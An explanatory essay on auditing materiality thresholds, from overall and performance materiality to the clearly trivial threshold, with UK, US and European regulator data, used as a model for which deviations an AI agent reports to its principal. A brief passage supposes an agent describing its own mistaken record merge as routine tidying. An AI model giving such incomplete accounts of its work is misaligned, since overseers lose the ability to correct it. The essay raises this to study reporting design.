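# Audit Reporting Thresholds, from Clearly Trivial to Material, as a Model for What AI Agents Report

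## What auditors report and what an AI agent must decide to report

Audit reporting thresholds are amounts of money that auditors use to sort the errors they find in a company's accounts. An error above the highest threshold can change the auditor's published opinion. Auditors usually don't need to list errors below the lowest threshold, and auditing standards specify who should be told about the many in between. An AI agent, a software system that carries out long tasks for a person or organisation with little supervision, raises a similar problem. It makes mistakes and runs into things its instructions did not cover, and somebody has to decide which of these to report to the person in charge, and how soon.

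### The parties to an audit

Financial statements are the accounts that a company publishes, normally once a year. They consist of a balance sheet, a profit and loss account, a cash flow statement and explanatory notes. The company's directors are responsible for preparing them, and an outside auditor examines them. *EM2778*, a page of UK government guidance, defines an audit as the "independent examination of, and expression of opinion on" the statements. In the UK, that opinion is on whether the accounts give a "true and fair view" of the company's position and performance.

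The auditor reports to the shareholders, who own the company and vote on the auditor's appointment. Lenders, suppliers and employees may also read the opinion and rely on it, but the auditor generally owes a legal duty only to the shareholders, according to *Audit and Assurance in Context*, a guide for directors from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Inside the company, the auditor deals with management, who run the business and keep its books, and with the audit committee, the board members who oversee financial reporting and the audit. Auditing standards use a wider term, "those charged with governance", which also applies to organisations without an audit committee.

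Auditors cannot write the financial statements themselves, since they would then be reporting on their own work, and they cannot compel the directors to change a figure, as ICAEW explained in *Financial reporting* (2019). If the directors refuse to correct a serious error, the auditor's remedy is to qualify the opinion, which happens rarely at listed companies. Much of the auditor's influence therefore comes from telling management and the audit committee what is wrong while there is still time to correct it.

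A clean opinion also doesn't mean that every figure is correct. Many figures are estimates, such as how much unsold stock the company will have to write off. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, states in *The revised statement of auditor's responsibilities* (2025) that the auditor seeks "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, that the statements are free from material misstatement.

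### Misstatements and materiality

A misstatement is a difference, whether from error or fraud, between what a financial statement shows and what the accounting rules require. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2016) includes wrong amounts, items in the wrong category, and missing or incomplete notes. ICAEW's practical guide for audit firms, *Materiality in the audit of financial statements*, gives the example of a £15,000 invoice entered as £5,000. Misstatements in estimates are less clear-cut. If the auditor would accept any provision for obsolete stock between £160,000 and £200,000, and the company has booked £140,000, the misstatement is £20,000, the distance to the nearer end of the range.

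A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions users make based on the statements. Accounting rules usually define materiality this way, and auditors use that definition as their frame of reference under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2016), the companion standard on planning an audit. Auditors consider users as a group and not how an error might affect one particular reader with unusual needs. They may also assume that users know something about business and will study the accounts with reasonable care.

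American rules put the same idea in terms of the investor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of US public companies. Its standard *AS 2810* uses the Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

On either test, how much an error matters depends on the company. CEAOB (2022), the committee of European audit regulators, illustrates this with a misstatement of €25 million that management declines to correct. If the auditor has set materiality at €30 million, the company receives a clean opinion. If materiality is €20 million, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, telling readers that the accounts give a fair picture except for this matter. Even in the first case, the auditor reports the error to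 management and to those charged with governance (the people who oversee the company), but not to the public.

Size is only part of the test for materiality. The PCAOB gives the example of a small illegal payment, which can be material if it could plausibly expose the company to a large liability.

### The three thresholds

The €30 million and €20 million in the European example are overall materiality, the highest of three amounts that auditors set. ICAEW's guide gives the example of a smaller company, with revenue of about £13.6 million, whose auditor sets all three amounts using percentages and judgement. The table uses the guide's figures. Its "running list" is the auditor's record of all misstatements found that are not clearly trivial.

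| Threshold | Amount in the ICAEW example | Purpose | Error above it | Error below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | £140,000 | Marks the size at which misstatements, singly or together, could influence users | Material: if it stays uncorrected, the auditor modifies the published opinion | Normally leaves the opinion unchanged, unless its nature or its combination with other errors makes it material |
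| Performance materiality | £90,000 | Guides how much the auditor tests, leaving room for errors that add up or go undetected | No separate reporting duty | No separate reporting duty |
| Clearly trivial threshold | £7,000 | Keeps inconsequential errors off the running list | Goes on the running list and to management, then to the audit committee if uncorrected | Stays off the list, unless its nature or circumstances make it matter |

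Performance materiality governs the auditor's testing. It can be mistaken for an intermediate reporting line because it sits between two amounts that do affect what the auditor reports. An auditor who looked only for errors above £140,000 could miss several of £50,000 each, and would have no margin for errors that testing might not detect. The FRC calls this danger aggregation risk, the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed overall materiality. Testing to a lower figure reduces that risk but takes more work.

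The CEAOB report shows how much the sample grows as performance materiality falls. In one example, the auditor wants to test a set of transactions worth €200 million, expects no errors, and uses a confidence factor of 2, which reflects how sure the auditor wants to be. To get the sample size, the auditor divides the largest error tolerable in that test, here equal to performance materiality, by the confidence factor, then divides the €200 million by the result. The sample is 27 items when performance materiality is €15 million, 40 when it is €10 million, and 80 when it is €5 million.

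Once the auditor has found an error, performance materiality has little effect on whom the auditor tells. Suppose the company in the table has two errors that inflate profit, one of £60,000 and one of £100,000. Only the larger one exceeds performance materiality, but the auditor adds both to the running list, tells management about both and asks it to correct them. Neither error reaches the materiality threshold of £140,000 alone, but if management corrects neither, they add up to £160,000, which is a material misstatement.

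Performance materiality has some role in how auditors judge errors. McGraw Hill's *Working Paper for Evaluating Detected*, a textbook supplement, compares the misstatement in a single account with performance materiality and calls for an adjustment that brings the remaining error below that amount. This affects how much correction the auditor seeks, but it does not excuse the auditor from reporting a smaller error.

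Auditors must report misstatements even when they are below overall materiality. Unless the law forbids it, the FRC's standard on misstatements requires the auditor to tell management about every misstatement on the running list and to report any that remain uncorrected to those charged with governance. For the company in the table, reporting to management therefore begins at £7,000, one twentieth of overall materiality. The PCAOB's standard similarly requires US auditors to list every misstatement that is not clearly trivial and to give management the list in time for correction. ICAEW's guide for directors describes a duty to bring misstatements above the materiality threshold to the attention of management and the board, which could give a new director the impression that auditors don't report smaller ones.

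### What an agent meets on the way

An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose a housing charity gives an agent a backlog of 1,200 supplier invoices to match against orders, enter in the ledger and pay. The job runs for two days, and nobody watches each step. Early on, the agent swaps the day and month in some dates, then detects and corrects the mistake. Later, it finds two invoices with the same number and pays only the newer one. It merges two supplier records that look like duplicates, although its instructions did not mention supplier records. One supplier's bank details have changed since the last payment, and the agent sends £300 to the new account.

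Each of these is a deviation, meaning an error, unrequested action or departure from instructions by an agent that its principal might want to know about. They differ greatly in importance. Few finance managers would care about the dates. The merged records may do no harm, or may cause confusion months later if one of the two suppliers disputes a bill. The £300 payment is small but possibly the most serious event of the two days, because changed bank details are a well-known sign of invoice fraud.

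The idea behind materiality carries over fairly well to AI agents. A deviation is worth reporting if the principal might act differently on learning of it, such as by reversing a payment, changing the instructions, or stopping the job. The agent's designer has one advantage over an auditor, because an agent often has one identifiable principal who can say beforehand what matters. Auditors have to judge the needs of a whole class of readers, most of whom they never meet.

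Other features of the agent's position make reporting harder. Auditors examine accounts that other people prepared, and professional rules keep them independent of those people. An agent that reports its own deviations is reviewing its own work. If it merged two supplier records because it mistakenly believed they were the same firm, that belief will also lead it to describe the merger as routine tidying. Auditors also usually find errors before the accounts are published, when the directors can still correct them. An agent acts as it goes, so a payment to a fraudster may be beyond recovery by the time anyone reads about it.

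### The single escalation line

The simplest reporting rule for such an agent is a single escalation threshold. The agent interrupts its principal about anything above the threshold and otherwise carries on without reporting. The charity might tell the agent to stop and ask about anything that could cost more than a set amount. The principal can write this rule in a sentence and test whether the agent follows it, and there is only one boundary to argue about.

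The line can do harm whether it is set too low or too high. If it is too low, the finance manager is needlessly interrupted to hear about swapped dates, the agent stands idle until an answer comes, and after the thirtieth such message the manager may start approving them unread. That last effect is the most worrying, because a rule meant to ensure caution can then lead to careless approvals. If the line is too high, the £300 payment goes through unreported, and so does any run of small errors, however long.

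Moving the line reduces one cost and raises the other, and sometimes no position works well. Suppose the manager's time is worth £80 an hour and each interruption takes fifteen minutes, or £20. Sixty of the agent's deviations will each lose the charity £15 if nobody acts. Judged one at a time, none is worth a £20 interruption, but leaving all sixty unreported loses the charity £900. A lower line that caught all sixty would cost £1,200 in interruptions. If the agent instead collected them in a digest, a periodic summary that the principal reads later and that does not stop the work, the manager might deal with them in half an hour, at a cost of £40. The saving depends on the errors still being reversible when the manager reads the digest, so a digest would not help with the payment to the changed bank account, which needs attention before the money leaves.

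An auditor who finds a £15,000 error in the company in the table has more choices than the charity's agent. The auditor can record the error and keep working, track its combined total with other errors, raise it with management, and go to the audit committee only if it stays uncorrected. A comparable scheme for an agent would have several tiers, each with its own recipients and timing. More tiers would mean more boundaries to define and more chances to misclassify a deviation, and deviations reported in a digest would go unnoticed if nobody opened it. The question is whether, despite these drawbacks, graded tiers would serve the agent's principal better than a single line between escalating and staying silent.

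## Overall materiality and performance materiality

Auditing standards give no figure for overall materiality or performance materiality. They leave both to the auditor's professional judgement and require a written record of the reasoning. The large audit firms have set their own percentage ranges, so the auditor usually starts by choosing a line in the accounts and taking a percentage of it, then considers whether the result suits the company and the people who read its accounts.

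In an invented example, a listed manufacturer expects a pre-tax profit of £100 million this year and has net assets (what it owns less what it owes) of £500 million. Its auditor sets overall materiality at 5% of pre-tax profit, which is £5 million. Performance materiality is then £3.75 million if the auditor sets it at 75% of overall materiality, or £2.5 million at 50%.

### Choosing a benchmark

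To set materiality, auditors start from a line in the accounts called the benchmark, which should be a number that readers of the accounts care about. The usual benchmark for a business that exists to make money is profit before tax, according to the current edition of the UK standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025). If profit swings a lot from year to year, revenue or gross profit may work better. The choice also depends on financing. If a company is funded entirely by debt, its lenders may pay more attention to its assets than to its earnings.

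ICAEW's guide for audit firms gives further examples. Total assets may suit a property company, whose buildings are worth far more than a year's rent. Net assets may suit a start-up with little revenue. A charity's donations can rise and fall while its spending stays steady, so spending is the better base. In a family firm where the owner takes most of the profit as salary, the auditor can add that salary back to profit.

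Profit is a difficult benchmark when it is close to zero. An error that turns a profit into a loss seems material almost by definition, but ICAEW points out that this reasoning would force the auditor of a multi-billion-pound business that roughly broke even to work to a minute threshold. Auditors usually avoid this by averaging profit over three to five years or by switching to revenue. Some used to average several benchmarks, but ICAEW is wary of this method because the result can be uncomfortably large for at least one of the figures that readers care about.

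The choice of benchmark can matter more than the choice of percentage. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2013), which covered the six largest UK audit firms, gives the example of a retailer with revenue of £5 billion, gross profit of £2 billion and pre-tax profit of £500 million. One firm's guidance would have allowed materiality from £15 million, at the low end for pre-tax profit, to £200 million, at the high end for gross profit.

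Auditors of large British companies mostly use profit as their benchmark. *Materiality Level in Auditing* (Fernandes, 2025), a master's dissertation, covers 2,373 audit reports for the years 2015 to 2022 on companies in the FTSE 350, the index of the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. Some version of pre-tax profit was the benchmark in 65.1% of them and assets in 24.3%, with assets most common among financial and property companies. The use of profit may be declining, however. The FRC's *Snapshot 2*, which analyses 396 audit reports issued in 2021, shows that both reported and adjusted profit have become less common since 2015, while equity and combinations of benchmarks have become more common. Its sample also included 102 of the larger companies on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, and is described in detail in the FRC's *Auditor reporting*.

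### Adjusted profit

The standard lets auditors "normalise" profit when something exceptional has pushed it up or down. Suppose the manufacturer closed a factory at a one-off cost of £40 million, cutting its profit from £100 million to £60 million. Five per cent of the reported profit would be £3 million. An auditor who believes investors will disregard the closure can add the £40 million back and keep materiality at £5 million.

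The effect can be much larger than this. Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan's *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* examined 328 FTSE 350 audits for 2015. Auditors used some form of adjusted profit in 160 of them, and in 128 of those the adjustment produced a higher threshold than reported pre-tax profit would have. At Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, reported profit was £160 million, but the auditor took out about £1.3 billion of gains and losses, mainly on currency contracts, and set materiality at £66 million, which was 4.5% of the adjusted profit of £1,466 million. The same percentage of reported profit would have given £7.2 million.

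Rolls-Royce's auditor explained that revaluing the currency contracts made reported profit too volatile to be a sensible base for materiality, which is a fair argument. Other adjustments are harder to defend. Dwyer and colleagues found that in 69 of the 160 cases, auditors had removed recurring items such as interest or the amortisation of intangible assets, even though these are not exceptional. The FRC objected to this practice in 2013 and 2017. In its view, a company that writes down one property this year and a different one next year is bearing a normal cost of business.

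Yet investors often make the same adjustments themselves. At a meeting the FRC held for its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), they said that their main profit measure often adds back amortisation and write-downs of goodwill. If materiality depends on what would change a reader's decision, there is a good case for using the reader's own measure of profit as the benchmark. The FRC accepted on those grounds that adjusting for a recurring item can be consistent with the standard, if the auditor explains the adjustment. But in the 2015 reports, about 80% of the auditors who excluded items did not state how much they had excluded.

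### Choosing a percentage

The UK standard gives two example percentages, 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body, and says that higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. The percentage for profit is higher because profit is normally much smaller than revenue.

The firms' own guidance is more specific and varies a good deal. In its 2017 review, the FRC compared eight UK firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Grant Thornton, KPMG, Mazars, Moore Stephens and PwC) and published their ranges without saying which firm was which. The table gives the ranges for "public interest entities" (listed companies, banks and insurers) and applies them to the manufacturer with its £100 million profit.

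| Firm | Overall materiality, % of pre-tax profit | Overall materiality for the manufacturer | Performance materiality, % of overall | Performance materiality for the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5–10% | £5m–£10m | Up to 70% | Up to £7m |
| B | 3–5% | £3m–£5m | 40–75% | £1.2m–£3.75m |
| C | 5–8% | £5m–£8m | 50% or 75% | £2.5m–£6m |
| D | 3–5% | £3m–£5m | 50–75% | £1.5m–£3.75m |
| E | 5–10% | £5m–£10m | 50–80% | £2.5m–£8m |
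| F | Up to 5% | Up to £5m | 50% or 75% | Up to £3.75m |
| G | 3–10% | £3m–£10m | 50–75% | £1.5m–£7.5m |
| H | 5–10% | £5m–£10m | 40–75% | £2m–£7.5m |

Firms B, D and F would allow materiality of at most £5 million, which is the minimum that firms A, C, E and H would allow. The FRC observed that differences of this size could lead to significantly different audits, including different conclusions. The gap was wider with net assets as the benchmark, and the FRC put the possible range for a company like this at £1 million to £25 million.

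The two sets of ranges also compound, so firm B could test the manufacturer's accounts to £1.2 million and firm E to £8 million, nearly seven times as much, while both followed their own guidance.

Auditors use a narrower range of percentages than the guidance permits. The FRC found that 5% was the most common percentage in FTSE 350 audits that used profit as the benchmark, although many auditors in its 2013 sample had simply used the maximum their firm allowed. Dwyer and colleagues found percentages from 2% to 8.6% for profit benchmarks, and from 0.41% to 3% for assets and other benchmarks. Investors told the FRC in 2017 that they typically expected materiality to be no more than 5% of pre-tax profit, and the FRC asked firms to justify anything higher. By then, four of the six firms in the 2013 review had introduced lower thresholds for profit.

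Some of the remaining variation seems to come from the auditor rather than the company. Fernandes found that a change of audit firm often coincided with a change in the materiality level and the benchmark. This suggests that materiality depends partly on each firm's own practice, although a new auditor may have good reason to be more cautious, so the pattern does not prove that either firm was wrong. A higher threshold means less testing. Dwyer and colleagues cite a study of 2,150 American audit clients by Choudhary and colleagues (2019), in which higher materiality was associated with fewer audit hours, fewer proposed corrections and, in extreme cases, more companies restating their accounts.

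### Adjusting for the people who read the accounts

A percentage of a benchmark is only a starting point. In ICAEW's worked example of the smaller company with £140,000 of overall materiality, the auditor had used 1.5% of revenue in earlier years, which this year would have given £204,000. But revenue had risen because of exceptional orders that the company did not expect to win again, and adjusted profit had fallen from £303,000 to £161,000. A threshold of £204,000 would have been more than the year's adjusted profit. The auditor cut the percentage to 1%, which gave £140,000 after rounding.

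The audit committee can also press for a different figure. The FRC spoke to 36 audit committee chairs for its 2017 review, and most were content with the level their auditor had proposed. At one company, the committee argued that materiality was too high. The auditor lowered it, and the committee agreed to a higher audit fee for the extra precision.

Some items need a lower threshold than the accounts as a whole. Readers may care about a £50,000 error in a director's pay even if £5 million is the right threshold overall. The UK standard requires the auditor to set a lower threshold for a particular item if smaller misstatements in it could reasonably be expected to influence readers. It mentions directors' pay, dealings with related parties (people or businesses with close ties to the company), and research costs at a drug company. In ICAEW's example, the auditor sets a threshold of £5,000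 for transactions with individuals who are related parties, against £140,000 for everything else, and uses a threshold of £4,000 when testing those transactions.

Auditors can also use a lower level when amounts within one set of accounts differ greatly in scale. ICAEW describes a pension scheme with £1 million of investments and £250,000 of contributions from its members. Any sensible percentage of the investments would be too high a threshold for the contributions, so the auditor bases overall materiality on the investments and sets a lower figure for the contributions.

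In 2013 the FRC found that firms encouraged separate materiality levels for particular balances, but that none of the 26 audits it reviewed had used them. The firms instead required more detailed work on sensitive areas, such as directors' pay, whatever the materiality level. This may protect readers just as well, but it gives an audit committee no stated amount to question. By 2017 some audit reports disclosed such separate levels, and investors complained that the explanations were unclear.

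### Revising materiality when results change

Auditors often set materiality before the financial year has ended, using forecast profit. The UK standard requires them to revise it if they learn something that would have led them to set a different amount initially, such as a decision to sell a large part of the business or results that differ greatly from the forecast.

If the manufacturer's profit came in at £70 million instead of £100 million, overall materiality at 5% would fall from £5 million to £3.5 million. An uncorrected error of £4 million, previously below overall materiality, would now exceed it. Performance materiality at 75% would fall from £3.75 million to about £2.6 million, and tests designed around the higher figure might no longer be enough. The standard therefore requires the auditor to consider whether to do more work, even in the last weeks of the audit.

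In three audits in the FRC's 2013 sample, results fell short of the forecast, but the files contained no evidence that anyone had considered revising materiality. One of these teams wrongly told the audit committee that results had beaten the forecast. In two more audits, the team noticed the shortfall but did not check whether the work already done was still sufficient.

Later year-to-year evidence suggests that materiality thresholds respond weakly to bad news. Fernandes found no significant relationship between a fall in a company's revenue or profit and a change in its materiality threshold. Carvalho (2025), in *COVID-19's Impact on Defining Materiality*, another master's dissertation, followed FTSE 100 companies from 2015 to 2024 and found no systematic reduction in thresholds during the pandemic. Auditors mainly responded by changing or adjusting their benchmarks. That can be sensible,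 since a temporary collapse in profit does not necessarily make investors care about much smaller errors. But if an auditor changes the benchmark whenever the formula produces an inconveniently low threshold, the formula no longer constrains the auditor.

The rules may change. In 2017 the FRC suggested that standard setters consider guidance on loss-making companies and on the use of forecasts. The 2025 edition of the UK standard still has no paragraph on loss-making companies. The British standards are modelled on those of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules a revision of the international materiality standard to begin in 2027, with a final text in 2029.

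### From overall to performance materiality

Auditors informally call the gap between overall and performance materiality the "haircut". Its size depends on how many errors the auditor expects to find and how many they expect to miss. ICAEW compares two companies in the same industry with similar revenue, assets and shareholders. The first has strong internal controls (the checks a company runs on its own bookkeeping), and its auditor expects no corrections. The second has weak controls, and its auditor expects many. Overall materiality should be about the same for both because the readers of their financial statements have the same needs, but performance materiality should be lower for the second. Performance materiality typically ranges from 75% of overall materiality where risk is low to 50% where it is high.

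In practice, auditors seem to let risk influence both overall materiality and performance materiality. Carvalho found that overall materiality, relative to total assets, tended to be lower at riskier companies, where risk was a combination of debt, losses, volatile returns and poor liquidity.

Errors in previous years are the most direct evidence of what to expect, but they can mislead if the auditor ignores the current year's results. In one audit in the FRC's 2013 review, the team justified a high performance materiality by pointing to a history of few misstatements, then found many more than it expected and did not change the figure. In another, the team raised performance materiality from 50% to 75% of overall materiality, partly because overall materiality had fallen. This kept the amount of testing down, but the gap between performance and overall materiality is supposed to reflect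 the risk of error, not the auditor's workload.

The FRC noted in 2017 that a large number of misstatements casts doubt on a company's controls even if management corrects them all. Some firms required their teams to consult technical specialists when uncorrected misstatements approached performance materiality, but no firm required this for a large number of corrected ones.

A first-year audit needs extra caution because the auditor does not yet know where the company tends to make errors. Three of the eight firms in the FRC's 2017 review recommended a lower performance materiality for first-year audits, which the FRC called good practice. ICAEW's example involves a milder version of the same problem. The company had changed some of its accounting staff, so the auditor rated the risk as medium and set performance materiality at 65% of overall materiality.

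In more recent reports, performance materiality is usually 75% of overall materiality. This was the most common figure in the FRC's sample of reports from 2021, although one firm used 50% in more than a third of its reports. According to Brooks Macdonald's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025), the British wealth manager's auditor set performance materiality for the group at £866,100. This was 75% of overall materiality, the same percentage as the year before.

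Setting performance materiality below overall materiality affects both what the auditor tests and how much. ICAEW illustrates this with prepayments, bills that a company has paid in advance, at a company with overall materiality of £140,000 and performance materiality of £105,000. If prepayments total £90,000, the auditor can skip testing them, since even a completely wrong figure would be too small to matter by itself. At £120,000, the auditor would probably compare the total with what the business would be expected to have prepaid. At £250,000, the auditor may need to test a sample of individual bills.

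Under the assumptions in the European regulators' sampling example, the manufacturer's auditor would test 107 items if performance materiality were £3.75 million and 160 if it were £2.5 million. Lowering performance materiality from 75% to 50% of overall materiality would therefore increase the number of items tested by about half.

### What the reduction buys

The standard requires performance materiality to bring aggregation risk down to an "appropriately low level" but does not quantify that level. A stylised model can show roughly what the reduction achieves, though it does not reproduce any firm's method.

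The manufacturer's accounts can be divided into nine areas, such as sales, stock, wages and loans. After the audit, each area still contains some error that nobody has found or corrected. If these errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1 million, most of them will be smaller than £1 million, and they are as likely to overstate profit as to understate it.

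The chance of an error above £5 million in any one area is less than one in a million. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of the number of areas. For nine areas it is √9 × £1 million, or £3 million. The total will therefore exceed £5 million in one direction or the other in about 10% of such audits, which would miss a material misstatement made up entirely of immaterial ones.

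Now suppose the auditor tests to a lower performance materiality and the remaining errors shrink in proportion. At 75%, the standard deviation is £0.75 million for each error and £2.25 million for the total, and the chance of exceeding £5 million falls to about 2.6%. At 50%, the standard deviation of the total is £1.5 million and the chance is about 0.09%. A modest reduction in each error cuts the risk steeply because totals above £5 million lie much further out in the tail of the curve.

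All of this assumes that the errors in the nine areas are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, they are always in the same direction and none cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is nine times that of a single area instead of three times. For cases in between, where every pair of areas has the same correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the total is √(9 × (1 + 8*r*)) times that of a single area.

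| Correlation between areas | Chance that the total exceeds £5m, no reduction | Errors scaled to 75% | Errors scaled to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 23% | 7% |
| 1 (perfectly correlated) | 58% | 46% | 27% |

Even a weak correlation between errors removes much of the haircut's benefit. At a correlation of 0.1, the 75% haircut only brings the risk back down to 10%, the same as with independent errors and no haircut. If errors are perfectly correlated, halving every error still leaves a 27% chance that the total is material.

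Real errors are often connected. A faulty accounting system can affect sales, stock and payables together, and a badly trained bookkeeper may repeat the same mistake across several accounts. Managers who want to report a higher profit may skew every estimate in that direction. ICAEW warns that estimates can each look reasonable alone but suggest bias when the auditor considers them together. The table understates the effect of such bias because it assumes that the average error is zero.

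Published models for auditors have also assumed that errors are independent. *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (*Journal of Accountancy*, 2008) describes a method of setting thresholds for the parts of a group. The method uses the binomial distribution to work out how many parts could contain a large undetected error at once, which assumes that an error in one part doesn't make an error in another more likely.

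The numbers in the illustration are not estimates for any real audit. Actual misstatements tend to include many small errors and a few very large ones, which a bell curve represents poorly, and lowering performance materiality may not shrink the remaining errors in exact proportion. Even in a more realistic model, though, the result would still depend on whether the errors are independent. If an auditor finds the same mistake in two areas, setting performance materiality further below overall materiality cannot fully address the problem, and the auditor needs to trace the cause and look for it elsewhere. The same would apply to several copies of one AI model working side by side, because they are likely to share their mistakes.

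## The clearly trivial threshold

When an auditor finds an error during testing, they compare it with the clearly trivial threshold. If the manufacturer's auditor sets the threshold at 5% of the £5 million overall materiality, it is £250,000. The auditor then adds an error of £260,000 to the running list and normally leaves out one of £240,000.

Leaving an error off the auditor's running list has lasting effects, so the test for what auditors may leave off is strict. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2016), the British edition of the international standard ISA 450, defines uncorrected misstatements as those that the auditor has accumulated and management has not corrected. An error that is not on the list falls outside that definition. The auditor has no duty to ask management to correct it, and it does not count towards the final total that the auditor compares with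 overall materiality.

### What counts as clearly trivial

ISA 450 says that "clearly trivial" is "not another expression for 'not material'". At the manufacturer, a £3 million error is below overall materiality but is not trivial. Auditors sometimes confuse the two. In its 2013 review, the FRC found a group auditor whose instructions to the teams auditing subsidiaries described performance materiality as the level below which errors were "inconsequential". The same mistake at the manufacturer would raise the threshold from £250,000 to £3.75 million.

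To be clearly trivial, an error must be of a "wholly different (smaller) order of magnitude" than a material one, or of a wholly different nature. The standard does not define an order of magnitude, but the term usually means a factor of ten. By that measure, £500,000 would be the upper limit for a clearly trivial error at the manufacturer, and the word "wholly" suggests that the limit should be lower still.

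The error must also be clearly inconsequential by any criterion of size, nature or circumstances, both on its own and combined with other errors. An error of £240,000 may meet this test on its own, but not if it is one of thirty such errors. A much smaller error may fail because of what it concerns, such as a payment to a director's relative.

An auditor who has any doubt about whether an error is clearly trivial must treat it as not trivial. Suppose the stock records at one warehouse exceed the physical count by £200,000, and the auditor can't tell whether somebody miscounted or somebody is stealing. The amount is below the threshold, but the auditor puts it on the list because the cause is uncertain. This rule is sensible because an unnecessary entry takes only a few minutes to read, while a wrongly omitted error may never come up again.

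The American standard, the PCAOB's AS 2810, has the same rule on doubt and the same requirement to consider errors both alone and together. Its wording is slightly looser, since it omits "wholly" before "smaller order of magnitude" and "clearly" before "inconsequential". These omissions probably don't change how any error would be classified.

### Allowing for undetected errors

The two standards differ more in how they treat undetected errors. Both let the auditor set an amount below which errors are clearly trivial. Under ISA 450, the auditor must expect that these small amounts, added together, "clearly would not have a material effect". Under AS 2810, the auditor must set the amount so that errors below it would not be material even in combination with other misstatements, "considering the possibility of undetected misstatement".

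Suppose the manufacturer's running list already contains £2.5 million of uncorrected errors that inflate profit. The auditor also wants to keep £1.25 million, the gap between performance and overall materiality, as an allowance for errors that testing has missed. That leaves £1.25 million before the total reaches £5 million, which is room for only five more errors of just under £250,000. An auditor who considered those five alone could conclude that they are immaterial, because they total just under a quarter of overall materiality. The American wording requires the auditor to consider them together with the errors already on the list and any that testing has missed.

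ISA 450 deals with undetected errors at a later stage. If the total on the running list approaches overall materiality, the auditor must consider whether to change the audit plan, because undetected errors could take the total over the limit. AS 2810 includes the same check. The check is weak on its own because the running list excludes everything below the threshold, so the total may look further from materiality than it is.

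In practice, a careful auditor could reach the same threshold under either standard. ICAEW advises auditors working under the international standards to set a low threshold for a company with a history of many errors, so that unrecorded errors do not add up to an amount that management and the audit committee should know about.

### Designating and documenting the amount

A designated amount saves the auditor from debating each small difference. It is optional, and auditors don't set one when the audit committee asks to see every error, as some do. It works only for errors that have an amount. If the notes to the accounts describe an accounting policy wrongly, the auditor has to judge the mistake against the definition of "clearly trivial".

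ISA 450 and its Australian version, issued by the country's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), require the auditor to record in the audit file the amount below which errors would be clearly trivial. Neither standard explains why, but a written figure is useful in several ways. Without one, a reviewer who sees that a £240,000 error is missing from the list of errors can't tell whether the team judged it trivial or forgot it. A written figure also helps team members working on different accounts apply the same limit. And if the figure is on file before testing begins, it is harder for the team to quietly raise it when an awkward error turns up.

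The threshold should also change if overall materiality does. If the manufacturer's profit falls to £70 million and overall materiality to £3.5 million, a 5% threshold falls to £175,000. An error of £200,000 that the team left off the list a month earlier now belongs on it, but the team may not have a convenient record of it. Auditors who think materiality might fall therefore have a reason to start with a lower threshold than they strictly need.

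### The percentages auditors use

The standards don't suggest a percentage, but audit firms have settled on similar ones. All eight firms in the FRC's 2017 review allowed a threshold of between 0% and 5% of overall materiality. In the 2013 review, one of the six firms had allowed up to 10%. Two had a default of 2%, and two had recently at least doubled their default. The FRC described those increases alongside other changes that could reduce audit work, at a time of downward pressure on audit fees.

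Of the 26 audits in the 2013 review, 16 used 5%, seven used 2% and three used 1%. Nearly all of these figures were either the default in the firm's template or the maximum the firm allowed, and few of the files included a justification for the choice.

CEAOB's *Materiality in the Context of an Audit* (2022) gives more recent figures from 495 audits of listed companies, banks and insurers in 21 European countries, with year-ends from 2018 to 2020. The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) carried out all of them. Auditors set the threshold at 5% of overall materiality in 84% of these audits, at 10% in 12% of them, and at some other figure in the remaining 4%. Again, the regulators rarely saw a justification for the figure. The sample was not statistical, so the percentages may not hold for European audits generally.

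Roughly 60 audits in the sample set the threshold at 10%. Only one of the four firms had guidance that allowed this, and it carried out 152 of the audits in the sample. If all the audits at 10% followed their firm's guidance, they were all carried out by that firm and made up about two in five of its audits.

A standard percentage is easy to apply, and an audit committee can compare it with the figure at another company. But auditors may also use one to avoid criticism. The FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* describes discussions in which some participants worried that inspectors would automatically criticise a materiality figure outside the firm's guidance or common practice. The same worry could discourage an auditor from departing from 5%, although a lower threshold should be easier to defend than a higher one.

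Firms that use the same percentage can still set different thresholds, because they apply it to different overall materiality figures. Leaving aside the firm that set no minimum, the eight British firms' ranges for the manufacturer's overall materiality ran from £3 million to £10 million. At 5%, the threshold for the same company could be anywhere from £150,000 to £500,000.

### How many small errors add up to a material one

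Whatever percentage the auditor chooses, enough errors below the threshold can add up to a material amount. Let *M* be overall materiality and *f* the threshold as a fraction of it. An error can stay off the list on size alone if it is below *fM*. If *n* errors just under that size all inflate profit, they total about *nfM*, which reaches *M* when *n* is about 1/*f*.

The table applies this to the manufacturer and adds the number of audits at each level in the two samples.

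| Threshold, % of overall materiality | Amount for the manufacturer | Errors just below it that total about £5m | FRC 2013 (26 audits) | CEAOB 2022 (495 audits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £50,000 | 100 | 3 | Included in "other" (4%) |
| 2% | £100,000 | 50 | 7 | Included in "other" (4%) |
| 5% | £250,000 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 10% | £500,000 | 10 | None | 12% |

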